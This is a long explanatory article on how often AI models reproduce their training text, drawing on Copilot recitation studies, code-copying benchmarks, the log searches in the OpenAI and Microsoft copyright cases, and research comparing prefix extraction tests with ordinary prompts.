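The last step removed items such as the Greek alphabet, the prime numbers and the usual code for reading a Wikipedia list with a popular software package. Ziegler called the remaining 41 "recitations". That is one every ten user weeks (95% confidence interval: 7 to 13 weeks), or about one in 11,000 suggestions.

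This result depends heavily on how Ziegler sorted the matches. If he had removed only the near-repeats, his count would have been more than four times as high. GitHub published the matches so that others could sort them differently. The developers who helped label them expressed doubt in fewer than 10% of cases.

Most recitations occurred near the start of a file, where Copilot had little context. All 41 passages appeared in at least ten training files, and 35 of them in more than a hundred. In one case, Copilot suggested beginning an empty file with the GNU General Public License, which appeared about 700,000 times in its training data.

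These figures are now mainly of historical interest. GitHub soon changed Copilot to require some existing content in a file, which would have prevented some of the recitations. Assistants now also handle much larger tasks. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) describes coding agents that read a problem statement, edit a repository, run tests and open a pull request (a proposed change for the project's maintainers to review). One dataset contains nearly a million pull requests that agents opened in less than a year.

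### Where "about 1%" comes from

GitHub later gave a different kind of figure. In December 2022, its product page *Your AI pair programmer* said that "about 1%" of suggestions may contain a match longer than about 150 characters with the training set. The page cited "latest internal research" but gave no sample size, programming language or method. In August 2023, GitHub (2023) wrote that "previous research" suggested matches in less than one percent of suggestions. GitHub's documentation still gave that figure in June 2026.

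Neither of the later statements mentions a new study, so the percentage that users see today seems to come from unpublished research done several years ago on models that GitHub has since replaced.

The later figure is also easy to confuse with the 2021 result. It counts all matches per suggestion, including standard solutions, while the 2021 figure counts only distinctive passages per user week, after manual sorting. Copilot made about 1,150 suggestions per user week in the trial. At that pace, a 1% rate would mean 11 or 12 matches per user week, compared with one recitation every ten user weeks in the 2021 result.

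The closest comparison is with Ziegler's 473 matches before sorting, or 0.1% of suggestions. That is a tenth of the later figure, and the thresholds don't clearly explain the gap. Six average lines of code are often longer than 150 characters, but code full of symbols can be much denser, and one of Ziegler's examples has 100 "words" in 100 characters. The later research may have covered other languages, longer suggestions or a newer model.

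Match rates also vary widely around the average. According to GitHub's 2023 post, matches almost never occur in an existing application with plenty of surrounding code, but are far more common in an empty or nearly empty file. A beginner who starts a new exercise every day could therefore see many more matches than a professional who maintains one large program.

### The duplicate-code filter and code referencing

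Copilot's filter also checks for matches of about 150 characters, as Ippolito and colleagues had estimated. It compares each suggestion and the surrounding code with an index of all public repositories on GitHub. According to the 2022 product page, the filter ignores spaces and line breaks and also catches near matches. The check has to finish within 10 to 20 milliseconds to avoid delaying the suggestion.

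Users, or the organisations they work for, can block matching suggestions from appearing or allow them and receive a reference. Code referencing lists the files that contain the matching code and any licence GitHub found for them. GitHub also offers the check to makers of other tools through Microsoft's Azure service.

References would be a good source of data on real use, but they cover only part of it. In the editor, Copilot records a match only if the user accepts the suggestion unchanged. Its cloud agent puts matches in the session log, where a user may never look. The index leaves out private repositories and code hosted outside GitHub, and GitHub updates it only every few months. As with any proxy corpus, the presence or absence of a match doesn't show whether the model copied the code.

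GitHub recommends testing the feature by deliberately producing a match. When the user types `function fizzBuzz()`, Copilot will typically suggest a common solution that also exists in public repositories. FizzBuzz is a beginner's exercise in which a program counts upwards, replacing multiples of three with "Fizz" and multiples of five with "Buzz". In GitHub's sample log, one matching file has a restrictive licence and another has no licence that GitHub could identify, but either programmer could have written the code without the other's file.

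### Why programs resemble each other

A programmer has much less freedom than a writer of prose. The language dictates the keywords and punctuation, software packages dictate the names of their functions, and conventions govern the layout. For a short task, there may be only a few sensible solutions. Many programmers would write this Python function for identifying leap years in almost the same way:

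```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

The second line is 61 characters long without its indentation, so it would count as a match under Aerni and colleagues' 50-character rule. The next version does the same job, but two people would hardly write it independently:

```python
def is_leap_year(yr_in):
    # Pope Gregory's fix, as Grandpa explained it
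    gregory_skips = yr_in % 100 == 0 and yr_in % 400 != 0
    return yr_in % 4 == 0 and not gregory_skips
```

Neither the comment nor the name `gregory_skips` affects the result, so a model that produced both would probably have copied them.

Programmers paste boilerplate, such as licence notices, configuration files and setup code, into thousands of projects. A match with boilerplate is therefore weak evidence about whether a model also copies original work.

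In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) measured how much code a model reproduces without having trained on the particular examples. They compared versions of OLMo 3 32B from before and after a late stage of training that included the test functions. Each version received up to 250 tokens of the original file, ending with the function's signature (the line that gives its name and inputs). The earlier version completed 1.2–4.3% of the functions nearly verbatim, depending on the dataset. Across all the models they tested, only 0.3–1.0% of functions were reproduced by the later version but not the earlier one.

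Much of the raw match rate therefore had nothing to do with that stage of training. Those matches weren't all coincidence, however, because the earlier training data probably also contained some of the functions or close copies of them.

Text matching can also miss copying. Meeus and colleagues had a coding agent run each original function and the model's version on about ten inputs and compare the results. With OLMo 3 32B, a further 1.0–3.4% of functions were worded differently from the original but behaved like it in at least 80% of cases. The earlier version of the model had failed to reproduce these functions. One had completely reorganised code but contained the same fixed values for particular cities as the original. Neither the company's rates nor the tests described below would reliably detect this kind of copying.

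### LiCoEval and other independent tests

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *LiCoEval*, looked for a rule that would separate copied code from code that has to be alike. They had WizardCoder, a model with public training data, complete 10,000 Python functions from that data and 10,000 that it had not seen. Similarity alone did not separate the groups, because the model sometimes reproduced even an unseen function exactly. The team therefore counted a case as "striking similarity" only if it met four conditions:

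- The body of the original function has more than ten lines.
- Its cyclomatic complexity is above 3. This number measures how many independent routes a program can take through the code, and each "if" or loop adds one.
- The similarity between the two texts is above 0.6 on the highest of three measures, one of which is edit distance.
- The two versions share at least one identical comment.

WizardCoder produced 24 completions that met the rule, all for functions from its training data. A second round, with new functions and an additional model, produced another 33, again all for functions from the training data. Five developers and three lawyers then examined those 33 completions, each paired with the original function, without knowing where the code came from. On average, each reviewer ruled out independent creation for 32 of the 33 pairs.

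The rule therefore raises few false alarms, but it misses a lot of copying. It would exclude the distinctive leap-year function above because it is too short, and any long copy without a shared comment. Xu and colleagues accept this and describe the rule as a minimum standard.

They then tested 14 models on 4,187 functions from widely copied files. The rate was 2.01% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1.12% for GPT-4o and 0.60% for GPT-4 Turbo. Codestral, a coding model, had the highest rate, at 2.17%, and one small model had no cases. These rates don't describe everyday programming. Half of the functions came from files that occurred in at least 54 projects, and the prompt included the beginning of the original file, with its header comments, which makes the test close to a prefix test. A programmer who needs a new function doesn't normally supply the opening of somebody else's file.

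Colombo, Mariani and colleagues (2025) used a more realistic request in *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code*. They gave GPT-4 Turbo the signature and description of a Java method, similar to a function, and asked for the code. The methods came from 146 popular projects with copyleft licences, which allow reuse only on conditions such as releasing the new program under the same licence. The model answered each request five times, and a plagiarism detector scored every answer from 0 to 1. The table shows the share of 6,917 methods with a score above 0.7.

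| What the model received | Average of five answers | Closest of five answers |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and description | 1.48% | 3.35% |
| The same, plus the rest of the original class | 9.73% | 19.50% |

Close matches were about six times as common when the model was given the rest of the class, the group of related methods and data to which the original method belonged. GitHub observed that surrounding code makes matches rarer, but its users were mostly working on their own programs, whereas Colombo and colleagues supplied the code that surrounded the original method. Such context can help a model to continue a memorised file. It also contains names and helper functions that any correct solution would have to use, so some of the extra matches may have been unavoidable. A comparison with methods newer than the training data would help to separate the two effects, but the study doesn't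 include one.

In one of its examples, a method called `minimumBribes` is described only as counting how many people overtake a particular person in a queue. GPT-4 Turbo nevertheless wrote code that printed the same message as the original, "Too chaotic", and received a score of 1.0. The model can't have produced that message by chance. But the method solves a well-known programming puzzle whose instructions require those words, so thousands of independent solutions contain them. The match is good evidence that the model was trained on the puzzle, but weak evidence that it copied this solution.

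### Agents that write whole programs

Researchers have published little about how often coding agents repeat training text, and no rate for everyday use comparable to the one in the 2021 study. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) examines duplicate code in agents' pull requests, but it looks for functions that repeat others in the same project. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) explains some of the obstacles to measuring such a rate. Most agents depend on closed models, and many let users choose between several models without recording the choice in the repository. Outsiders can collect an agent's public work, but they often can't tell which model wrote it, let alone search that model's training data.

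Agents may copy more or less than the early Copilot did. Copilot recited most in empty files, which an agent creates many of when it starts a new project, but an agent repairing an existing program has far more context than Copilot had. Agents can also copy code from installed packages or the web instead of from the model's parameters.

The best available figures come from an unusual task. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) asked four current models, working as agents, to rebuild published AI tools for biology. The agents received either the abstract or the full text of each tool's paper and had no web access. The original code for two of the tools is public, so the team could calculate what share of the tokens in an agent's files belonged to exact matches with that code of at least 25 tokens.

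For ProteinMPNN, a widely copied tool from 2022, the average overlap ranged from 0.0% to 6.3%. Claude Opus 5 averaged 6.3% when it received only the abstract and 1.6% when it received the full paper. For RFdiffusion3, a tool from 2025, no average was above 0.3%. Each average covers at most three attempts, so one unusual program could change it considerably.

Twenty-five tokens is only two or three lines of code, and some matches of that length may be boilerplate. But GPT-5.6 Sol's versions of ProteinMPNN averaged 0.0% and 0.2%, so the task doesn't require much overlap. Muthupandiyan and colleagues also found signs of recall in the agents' logs, and they call their combined results moderate evidence of memorisation for ProteinMPNN and little evidence for RFdiffusion3. The task named a specific tool to rebuild, which makes overlap with that tool more likely than in ordinary work. But the team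 searched only the original code of each tool, so they would have missed anything the agents repeated from other projects.

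## What have searches of millions of real conversations found?

Companies rarely let outsiders see how people use their commercial chatbots, but the US copyright cases against OpenAI and Microsoft are an exception. During discovery, when the parties to a lawsuit exchange evidence, the two companies handed over many millions of logged conversations, and experts searched them for passages from the plaintiffs' works.

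A federal court in New York is handling two groups of cases together. The plaintiffs in the news cases are The New York Times, the Daily News and several other newspapers, the Center for Investigative Reporting (CIR), The Intercept and the publisher Ziff Davis. The plaintiffs in the books case are the Authors Guild and thirteen authors, including John Grisham and George R.R. Martin. In September 2026, both sides asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. The public versions of the plaintiffs' filings leave out much of their evidence, so most of the known figures come from the defendants' briefs.

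### The published counts

| Works searched for | Whose expert searched | Logs | Matches | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the publishers' articles | OpenAI's | 20 million ChatGPT conversations | 24 passages | 0.00012% (1 in 830,000) |
| The Times and Daily News group | The publishers' | Not stated | Not stated | 0.00011% |
| Ziff Davis | The publisher's | Not stated | Not stated | 0.00002% |
| CIR | The publisher's | Not stated | Not stated | 0.000008% |
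| The Intercept | The publisher's | Not stated | Not stated | 0.000002% |
| 212 books | OpenAI's | 20 million ChatGPT conversations | 14 passages | 0.00007% (1 in 1.4 million) |
| 212 books | The authors' | 108 million ChatGPT conversations | 31 passages | 0.00003% (1 in 3.5 million) |
| 212 books | The authors' | 8.2 million Copilot conversations | 24 responses | 0.00029% (1 in 340,000) |

OpenAI and Microsoft both report a count of 24, but this is a coincidence. OpenAI reports that its own expert found 24 verbatim passages from news articles in ChatGPT conversations. Microsoft (2026) reports 24 responses by its general chatbot, Copilot, that shared 30 words with the authors' books. Shawn Shan, an expert for the authors, found those responses, but Microsoft cites them in its defence. The shared text came from at most ten books, because Shan found nothing from the other 202.

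The Copilot rate is more than twice the ChatGPT rate for news, but the Copilot logs are not a random sample. According to The Verge's *Microsoft says virtually nobody was grabbing NYT articles through its chatbot*, Microsoft describes them as conversations containing keywords that pointed to the publishers' websites. Selecting conversations this way should raise the rate for news articles. It could raise or lower the rate for books, so 0.00029% isn't an estimate for Copilot use in general.

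Only the Copilot count has a stated minimum match length. OpenAI describes the news matches its expert counted as "verbatim" and the book matches as "verbatim or near-verbatim", but doesn't say how short a match could be. OpenAI says 12 of the 14 book passages had no more than 32 words, and the other two had 67 and 122. Only two book passages in 20 million conversations would therefore meet the usual research threshold of 50 tokens, or about 38 words.

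OpenAI gives the longest news passages as 29 and 43 words. Its numbered statement of facts lists the 29-word passage directly after CIR's rate and the 43-word passage directly after Ziff Davis's, so each may be the longest for that publisher only. If so, passages from The Times could be longer than either. The expert who found the 29-word match must also have used a lower minimum length than Shan, whose rule would have excluded it.

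The denominators also differ. The 20 million ChatGPT conversations contain 95 million responses, so a rate per response would be about a fifth of OpenAI's rate per conversation. The experts for CIR and The Intercept must have divided by more than 20 million, because their rates would otherwise correspond to 1.6 and 0.4 passages, and passage counts must be whole numbers. Their rates would fit nine and two passages in 108 million conversations, or eight and two in 95 million responses.

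Each publisher's expert searched for that publisher's articles, so the differences between these rates partly reflect the size of the archives. The highest rate, for The Times and the Daily News group, is almost the same as the rate from OpenAI's expert, who searched for all the publishers' works. Because the two sides are opponents, this agreement makes a large undercount by OpenAI's expert unlikely. It can't rule out problems that affected both sides, such as a distorted sample. The publishers' figures are also public only as OpenAI reports them.

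The measured rate of repetition depends more on the choice of works than on the choice of expert, so the rate for one group of works is a poor guide to the rate for another. PPC Land reports that the publishers are suing over 10.8 million articles, yet these yielded only 24 passages, while 212 books yielded 14. Repetition in the training data may explain the difference. Reviewers and bloggers quote popular books, whereas most of the articles are old and few people are likely to have copied them.

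### Questions about 710 articles

OpenAI's expert also tested the models directly, submitting prompts about 710 of the publishers' articles, which he picked at random. He found no regurgitation in any of the more than 68,000 answers, about 96 per article. The plaintiffs' experts ran far larger tests with prompts designed to extract the works, and obtained parts of a small share of them.

As in the experiment by Aerni and colleagues, the prompts were not designed to make the model copy text. But OpenAI's expert searched only for particular articles, so an answer made up entirely of sentences from Wikipedia could have gone undetected.

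A random sample of these articles also consists mostly of obscure ones. About 6 million of the 10.8 million are Times articles, dated from 1928 to 2024, and OpenAI says two thirds of those appeared before 1981. The publishers' works include sports results from 13 July 1941 and a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics. If every article had the same chance of selection, about 260 of the 710 would be Times articles from before 1981.

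Some of the articles may never have been in the training data. According to PPC Land, the publishers' experts contend that OpenAI trained on 6.3 million of them. If so, roughly 300 of the 710 would not have been in the training data, at least not as copies from those publishers. Even if all 710 had been, finding no copies in a sample of that size is compatible with the same prompts reproducing up to about 0.4% of the whole collection, or some 45,000 articles. The test is good evidence that asking about a typical article doesn't produce a copy of it, but it provides little information about the few articles that many other websites have quoted.

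### What the searches left out

The experts in these cases searched only for the plaintiffs' text. The experts' counts would not include the 180-word Wikipedia passage about black holes that Aerni and colleagues found in a Claude answer, even if ChatGPT had repeated it. They would also leave out song lyrics, software licences and articles from other newspapers.

The search for books covered only a small part of the text that a model is trained on. If the 212 books average 100,000 words each, they contain roughly 21 million words. OpenAI says that a useful model needs hundreds of billions to tens of trillions of words of training text. The books would make up about 0.01% of a training set of 200 billion words, and far less of a larger one. The publishers' articles make up a bigger share, but the 0.00012% rate still measures only how often ChatGPT repeated those articles to its users, not how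 often it repeated training text of any kind.

The logs also cover only some uses of the models. The 20 million conversations come from the consumer version of ChatGPT. According to The New York Times's sanctions motion, OpenAI destroyed virtually all the logs from its API, which other companies use to build its models into their own software, and says it doesn't control its business customers' logs. The models at issue in the cases range from GPT-3 to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and OpenAI has since replaced them with several newer generations.

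### The model and the product

A log records only the text that the product showed its user. OpenAI describes four measures against regurgitation. Three change the model: removing repeated passages from the training data, adjusting the training procedure to discourage memorisation, and training the finished model to refuse requests for copyrighted text. The fourth is an output filter that checks text as the model writes it.

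In its brief in the books case, OpenAI confirmed earlier reports that this is a Bloom filter. The company considers it infeasible to check every answer against all the training data, so it ran internal tests to find passages its models were especially prone to repeat, and put those into the filter.

According to the publishers' motion, the work began in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's launch, and later became known as Project Giraffe. OpenAI's staff searched the training data for Times content and kept the passages whose "likelihood of regurgitation" exceeded a threshold. The publishers learned most of this from Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee who testified on the company's behalf. The public version of the motion omits the threshold and the test results.

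Such a filter targets the passages that would otherwise be most likely to appear in the logs. The logs alone are therefore not enough to tell whether a low count means that the model memorised little of the plaintiffs' work, that it refused requests for it, or that the filter caught the copies.

A Bloom filter can miss a copy with a few changed words, and a search of the logs for verbatim passages would miss it too. OpenAI's expert reduced this problem for books by counting near-verbatim matches, but OpenAI describes the 24 news passages only as verbatim.

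Some of the logs predate the filter. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI in March 2026 to produce 88 million logs from before the filter was introduced. These appear to be the two internal collections, of 78 million and 10 million conversations, that the publishers' motion describes. With the sample of 20 million, they total 108 million, the number that the authors' side searched.

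If so, about four fifths of the conversations behind the authors' count had no filter, but the authors' rate was still less than half that of OpenAI's expert. This comparison can't show how well the filter works, because the two sides may not have counted the same things. Most of the passages that OpenAI's expert found were close to 30 words or shorter, and a slightly stricter rule would have excluded many of them. OpenAI also says that the internal collections are not representative.

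The news counts may also include text copied from web pages rather than recalled from training. OpenAI says that when ChatGPT browses the web, it limits how many words from any one source can appear in the answer. When OpenAI reported the 24 passages, it didn't say whether any came from fetched pages.

### The fight over the sample

The publishers originally asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected, partly because of the cost of retrieving them, and proposed 20 million. The publishers accepted but reserved the right to ask for more. At the same rate, 120 million conversations would have contained about 144 passages instead of 24, perhaps enough to compare different models or periods.

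In an objection filed on 24 November 2025 to handing over all 20 million conversations, OpenAI (2025) argued that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the publishers' claims, and that the publishers conceded this. That figure does not measure regurgitation, since the publishers had not yet received the logs. It would also mean that fewer than 2,000 conversations were relevant, a limit far above the 24 that OpenAI's expert later found, though a conversation can be relevant without containing a verbatim copy.

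OpenAI objected mainly on privacy grounds. In a further memorandum in December, OpenAI (2025) also called the scale of the disclosure "irreconcilable" with the rule that discovery must be proportionate. The publishers pointed to a case in which Anthropic had offered five million pairs of prompts and answers. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) accepted that Anthropic had not filtered the pairs for relevance, but replied that the judge in that case never had to decide whether handing over unfiltered records in bulk was appropriate.

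Judge Wang acknowledged that the privacy concerns were sincere but ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after removing identifying details. Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the cases, upheld the order on 5 January 2026, in part because users had given OpenAI their conversations voluntarily.

By then OpenAI had delivered a version with more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. Judge Wang called it "unusable". OpenAI had used an AI tool to remove personal information and described the redactions as intentionally robust. It supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

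The publishers said that version still hid some of their names and web addresses, which made their searches harder. Redaction can only lower a count of exact matches, because it breaks copied passages into shorter pieces.

The publishers also accuse OpenAI of changing the sample. They say it deleted over a million of the selected conversations (5%) before delivery and replaced them with others. It replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. In their motion, the publishers round the total to 10%, or over two million, although these two figures add up to just under 9%. They argue that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had searched the web. One of their experts assessed the effect, but the public version omits the conclusion.

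Replacement on this scale is unlikely to have changed the order of magnitude. If all 24 passages came from the 91% of the sample that OpenAI left alone, the missing conversations would have to contain another 216 for the true rate to be ten times as high. That is almost a hundred times the rate in the rest of the sample, and it could happen only if the cause of a deletion or an error was closely connected with copying. A processing error that mainly affected web searches might have hidden copies from fetched pages, but probably not text from the model's parameters.

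Earlier deletions are harder to assess. The publishers say that OpenAI destroyed billions of consumer conversations that users had deleted or chosen not to save, including some after Judge Wang ordered the company in May 2025 to preserve such logs. People who delete their conversations may use ChatGPT differently from people who keep them. The court ordered OpenAI to search some of the logs awaiting deletion, but the public version of the motion omits the result.

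It also leaves out the total number of conversations, so the sample's share of all logs is uncertain. The publishers say that OpenAI compressed "tens of billions" of consumer logs, which made them unsearchable. If the total is at least 20 billion, the sample covers no more than 0.1%. The precision of a random sample depends mainly on how many conversations it contains, so a small share is not in itself a weakness. The more important question is whether every conversation had a similar chance of selection.

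The publishers' most serious accusation, based on the internal collections, is that OpenAI could have searched its logs all along. OpenAI told the court in 2024 that it had no efficient way to search its training data, and in 2025 that searching its logs for specific content would require a new system. In April 2026, Monaco testified about the tools from Project Giraffe and the two collections, from which OpenAI had already removed personal details. One collection, with 78 million conversations, existed by June 2023. Ian Crosby, the lead lawyer for The Times, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the company had "lied".

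OpenAI rejects this account. It told the court that Project Giraffe was meant to answer a different but closely related question, and that the 78 million conversations came from the same body of logs as the 20 million sample. In May 2026 it added that the publishers had been able to inspect that collection since April 2025. OpenAI responded to the sanctions motion by accusing the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). The company also calls the disputed conduct routine practice in a heavily contested case, according to *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026).

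The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to treat extensive regurgitation as an established fact. Such a ruling would penalize OpenAI for withholding evidence, without providing a new estimate of how often regurgitation happens. OpenAI cited the 24 passages again in a brief on 23 October 2026, so the court had evidently not barred it from doing so by then.

### Is ordinary use the right test?

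The parties also dispute whether these rates matter legally. Both companies argue that the rates show how little the models compete with the originals. OpenAI says that people don't use ChatGPT to get copies of old news articles, and that its models refuse such requests. Microsoft calls memorisation "more a hypothetical technical curiosity than a practical reality". It also argues that some regurgitation would not defeat its case, because courts have accepted other technologies that keep complete copies, such as Google's searchable database of books.

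Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, takes a similar view in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), which supports neither side. Under US law, a use of a copyrighted work is more likely to be fair if it is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose. Sag argues that courts should judge this by "outputs under realistic conditions", on the principle that technical copying doesn't replace the original if it doesn't pass the author's expression on to a new audience. He accepts, however, that indirect substitution can count as harm in some circumstances, and that it may matter whether a company obtained its copies lawfully.

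The plaintiffs argue that their case doesn't depend only on what users see. Authors Guild (2026) argues that the court must examine each act of copying separately, from the download of pirated books to the copies made during training, so the authors could win even if ChatGPT had never repeated a sentence. They also claim that new AI-generated books harm them by competing with their own, which no search for matching text can detect. MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026) reports that the publishers similarly say chatbot answers substitute for their articles, and that they quote Microsoft's own lawyer on the advantage of receiving an answer instead of a list of links.

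The authors claim that the models reproduce their books to users, but the public version of their brief omits the evidence. They also cite an OpenAI presentation according to which the training objective makes models "want to regurgitate" their training text. OpenAI says the authors admit that ChatGPT doesn't provide even excerpts of their books, but the 14 passages from OpenAI's own expert show that there are exceptions.

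A test based on ordinary use suits a claim that copies in answers replace the originals, because a copy can replace an original only if a reader receives it. The test has two weaknesses. Its result depends on the filter, which the developer can change or remove without altering the model. Also, even a tiny rate can produce many copies in a product with over a billion users. At OpenAI's rate of 24 passages in 20 million conversations, 20 billion conversations would contain about 24,000 passages from the publishers' articles, most of them probably no more than a few dozen words long.

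The Google Books decision, which both companies rely on, does not limit the question to ordinary use either. As OpenAI notes, the plaintiffs' experts in that case extracted 16% of a book through deliberate searches, and the appeals court took this into account before ruling for Google. A court could therefore consider both the logs and the deliberate tests.

So far, the court has done neither. PayAuthors noted in late October 2026 that the court had not ruled on the companies' arguments, and fair use was still undecided in November.

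## Do deliberate extraction tests predict what appears in ordinary use?

Anyone with a model and its training data can run a deliberate extraction test, but few people can search millions of real conversations. Several developers publish extraction test results when they release a model. These results would be more useful if they also indicated how often the model repeats training text to users who didn't ask for it.

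### How the prefix test became standard

In the first large study of this kind, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues had OpenAI's early model GPT-2 write 600,000 texts. They ranked the texts by how likely each was to contain memorised passages, examined 1,800 that ranked highly, and confirmed 604 as training text with OpenAI's help. Sampling with no prompt, the simplest of their three approaches, produced 191 of these. The memorised text included news reports, error logs and the complete MIT licence, which is common in free software. A third of the examined texts were memorised, but this doesn't measure how often GPT-2 repeats training text, because the team had chosen texts that seemed likely to contain it.

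The 604 examples were a tiny part of GPT-2's training data, and nobody could tell how much more the model had memorized. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) therefore started from the training data instead in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. In their prefix test, a passage counts as extractable if the model, given its opening and always picking the most probable token, reproduces the rest exactly. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789", they prompt the model with "My phone number is" and check whether it continues with "555-6789".

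The prefix test needs only one output per passage, whereas rival definitions of memorisation required training hundreds of models or generating thousands of outputs per passage. The team could therefore check a sample of 50,000 passages in a few hours. The test also gives a yes or no for each passage, and a percentage that developers can compare across models. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, had memorised at least 1% of its training corpus. Other researchers have since extracted memorised text from commercial chatbots. This shows that those models store training text, but not how often they repeat it in ordinary use.

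Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* and *Gemini 2.5* both describe models that repeat training text at lower rates than earlier generations. Such comparisons can depend on the choice of test passages. In *Gemma*, Google first found much lower rates than for its older PaLM models, but the test passages had little overlap with Gemma's training data. After a correction, the estimated rates were comparable. *Apertus* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes a test in which the models were prompted with openings of up to 5,000 tokens from books that the developers had inserted into the corpus up to 128 times. The continuations resembled the originals no more than unrelated books did. The developers credit a training method that leaves some tokens out of the objective, so that the model is never trained to predict every token of a passage.

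*Gemma* also calls the prefix test a "reasonable upper-bound". If that held for every kind of input, a low result would guarantee that users see little copied text.

### What a supplied opening leaves out

A user who hasn't quoted a passage can receive it only if the model first arrives at the opening on its own. Roughly,

chance of appearing = chance of reaching the opening × chance of completing it from there

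The prefix test measures only how often a model completes a passage once the opening is present, not how often the opening appears in ordinary use. In a hypothetical example, a model completes each of two passages 90% of the time, so they score the same on the test. One is a software licence whose opening appears in one answer in 1,000, so the full passage appears in about one in 1,100. The other is a paragraph from an obscure novel whose opening appears in one answer in 100 million, so the full paragraph appears in about one in 110 million.

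Models reproduce more memorised text when prompted with longer openings. In a sample weighted towards repeated text, Carlini and colleagues extracted 33% of passages from GPT-J with openings of 50 tokens and 65% with openings of 450. They concluded that because memorised text is hard to find, it is also less likely to be reproduced by accident. Users may well type a sentence that resembles one on a web page, but they rarely type 450 tokens of the page.

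The text before an opening also affects whether a passage counts as extractable. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) ran a prefix test on three assistants with 50,000 passages of web text, then repeated it with a related or unrelated document before each opening. They counted a passage as extractable if its 32-token continuation had a probability of at least about one in nine million. Adding a document moved more passages below this threshold than above it. Passages with much higher probabilities almost never fell below it, and context mattered less as the openings grew longer. The threshold is so low that many of the passages counted as extractable would practically never appear in an answer.

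Cooper and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared books with newer books by the same authors. By their standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But passages covering only 12.3% of the book had at least a 95% chance of appearing word for word within 100,000 attempts, even when each attempt started from the correct 50-token opening.

### Five kinds of input, one search

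These studies explain why a prefix test could overstate ordinary reproduction, but they don't compare it with other input. Barmina and colleagues made that comparison, in a framework they call PropMe. They tested three base models whose training data is public:

- Comma, with 7 billion parameters, learned from Common Pile, a corpus of openly licensed English text.
- DFM Decoder is a version of Comma that its developers trained further on a mixture of two thirds Danish text, from a corpus called Dynaword, and one third Common Pile.
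- OLMo 3 32B comes from a different developer and learned from about 6 trillion tokens of mostly web text.

Each model received five kinds of input. The first was no prompt, only the marker for the start of a document. The second added a single common word, such as "The", after the marker. The third consisted of everyday sentences from a collection written by volunteers. The fourth consisted of related sentences from sources that were not in the model's training data but resembled it, such as newer Wikipedia articles. The fifth consisted of training prefixes, which were the first 50 tokens of each of 1,000 randomly chosen training documents.

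The team collected 10,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens for each kind of input and each pairing of model and corpus. For the sentences and prefixes, they generated ten outputs from each of 1,000 prompts. DFM Decoder has two corpora, so there were four pairings and 200,000 outputs in total. The team used its search program, SimpleTrace, to check every output against the full corpus. The table shows the share of outputs that contained an exact match of at least 50 tokens, not counting loops such as "I'm sorry" repeated endlessly.

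| Input | Comma, Common Pile | DFM Decoder, Common Pile | DFM Decoder, Dynaword | OLMo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 17.7% | 1.9% | 11.0% | 41.4% |
| One common word | 10.9% | 6.5% | 3.3% | 8.6% |
| Everyday sentence | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Related sentence | 2.1% | 1.4% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Training prefix | 13.6% | 11.4% | 10.1% | 9.0% |

Training prefixes led to long matches about 12 to 27 times as often as everyday sentences did, and four to eight times as often as related sentences. The prefix test therefore gave an upper bound for natural sentences, though a very high one. It predicted the differences between models poorly. OLMo 3 had the lowest rate of the four pairings after training prefixes, the second highest after everyday sentences and by far the highest with no prompt. Four pairings are too few to show how closely the rates are related, but they are enough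 to rule out a fixed factor for converting one rate into another.

The prompt-free results also contradict the assumption that prompting with training prefixes gives an upper bound. Three of the four pairings produced more long matches with no input than with training prefixes. The exception was DFM Decoder with the English corpus, because the model mostly writes Danish when it has no prompt. Only 1.9% of its prompt-free outputs contained a long match with the English corpus, but 11.0% of the same outputs contained one with the Danish corpus.

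### Boilerplate from an empty page

A base model copies more when it has no prompt because it has to begin a document of some kind, and it tends to produce openings that were common in training. Many of these openings belong to licences, templates and other text that continues in the same way wherever it occurs. GPT-2 behaved like this too. In the 2020 study, Carlini and colleagues found several hundred copies of one video streaming site's user guidelines among the 200,000 texts that GPT-2 generated with no prompt.

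Barmina and colleagues inspected 100 matched outputs for each pairing and kind of input, concentrating on the longest matches, to see what their models had copied. Claude Opus 5.5 sorted the outputs into categories, which the team checked. With no prompt, about half of Comma's long matches were licences and about half came from outputs that looked like code, with some overlap. For OLMo 3, 72 of 100 were coding exercises or other code. DFM Decoder reproduced formulaic notices of auctions, rentals and the settlement of estates from 18th- and 19th-century Danish newspapers.

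When the prompt was an everyday sentence, the long matches included Bible passages and texts from reading comprehension exercises. A sentence from an academic article could lead the model to reproduce the open-access licence notice that often accompanies such articles. In everyday use, long copying is most likely to happen this way, because the user's topic can lead the model to a passage that appears many times in its training data.

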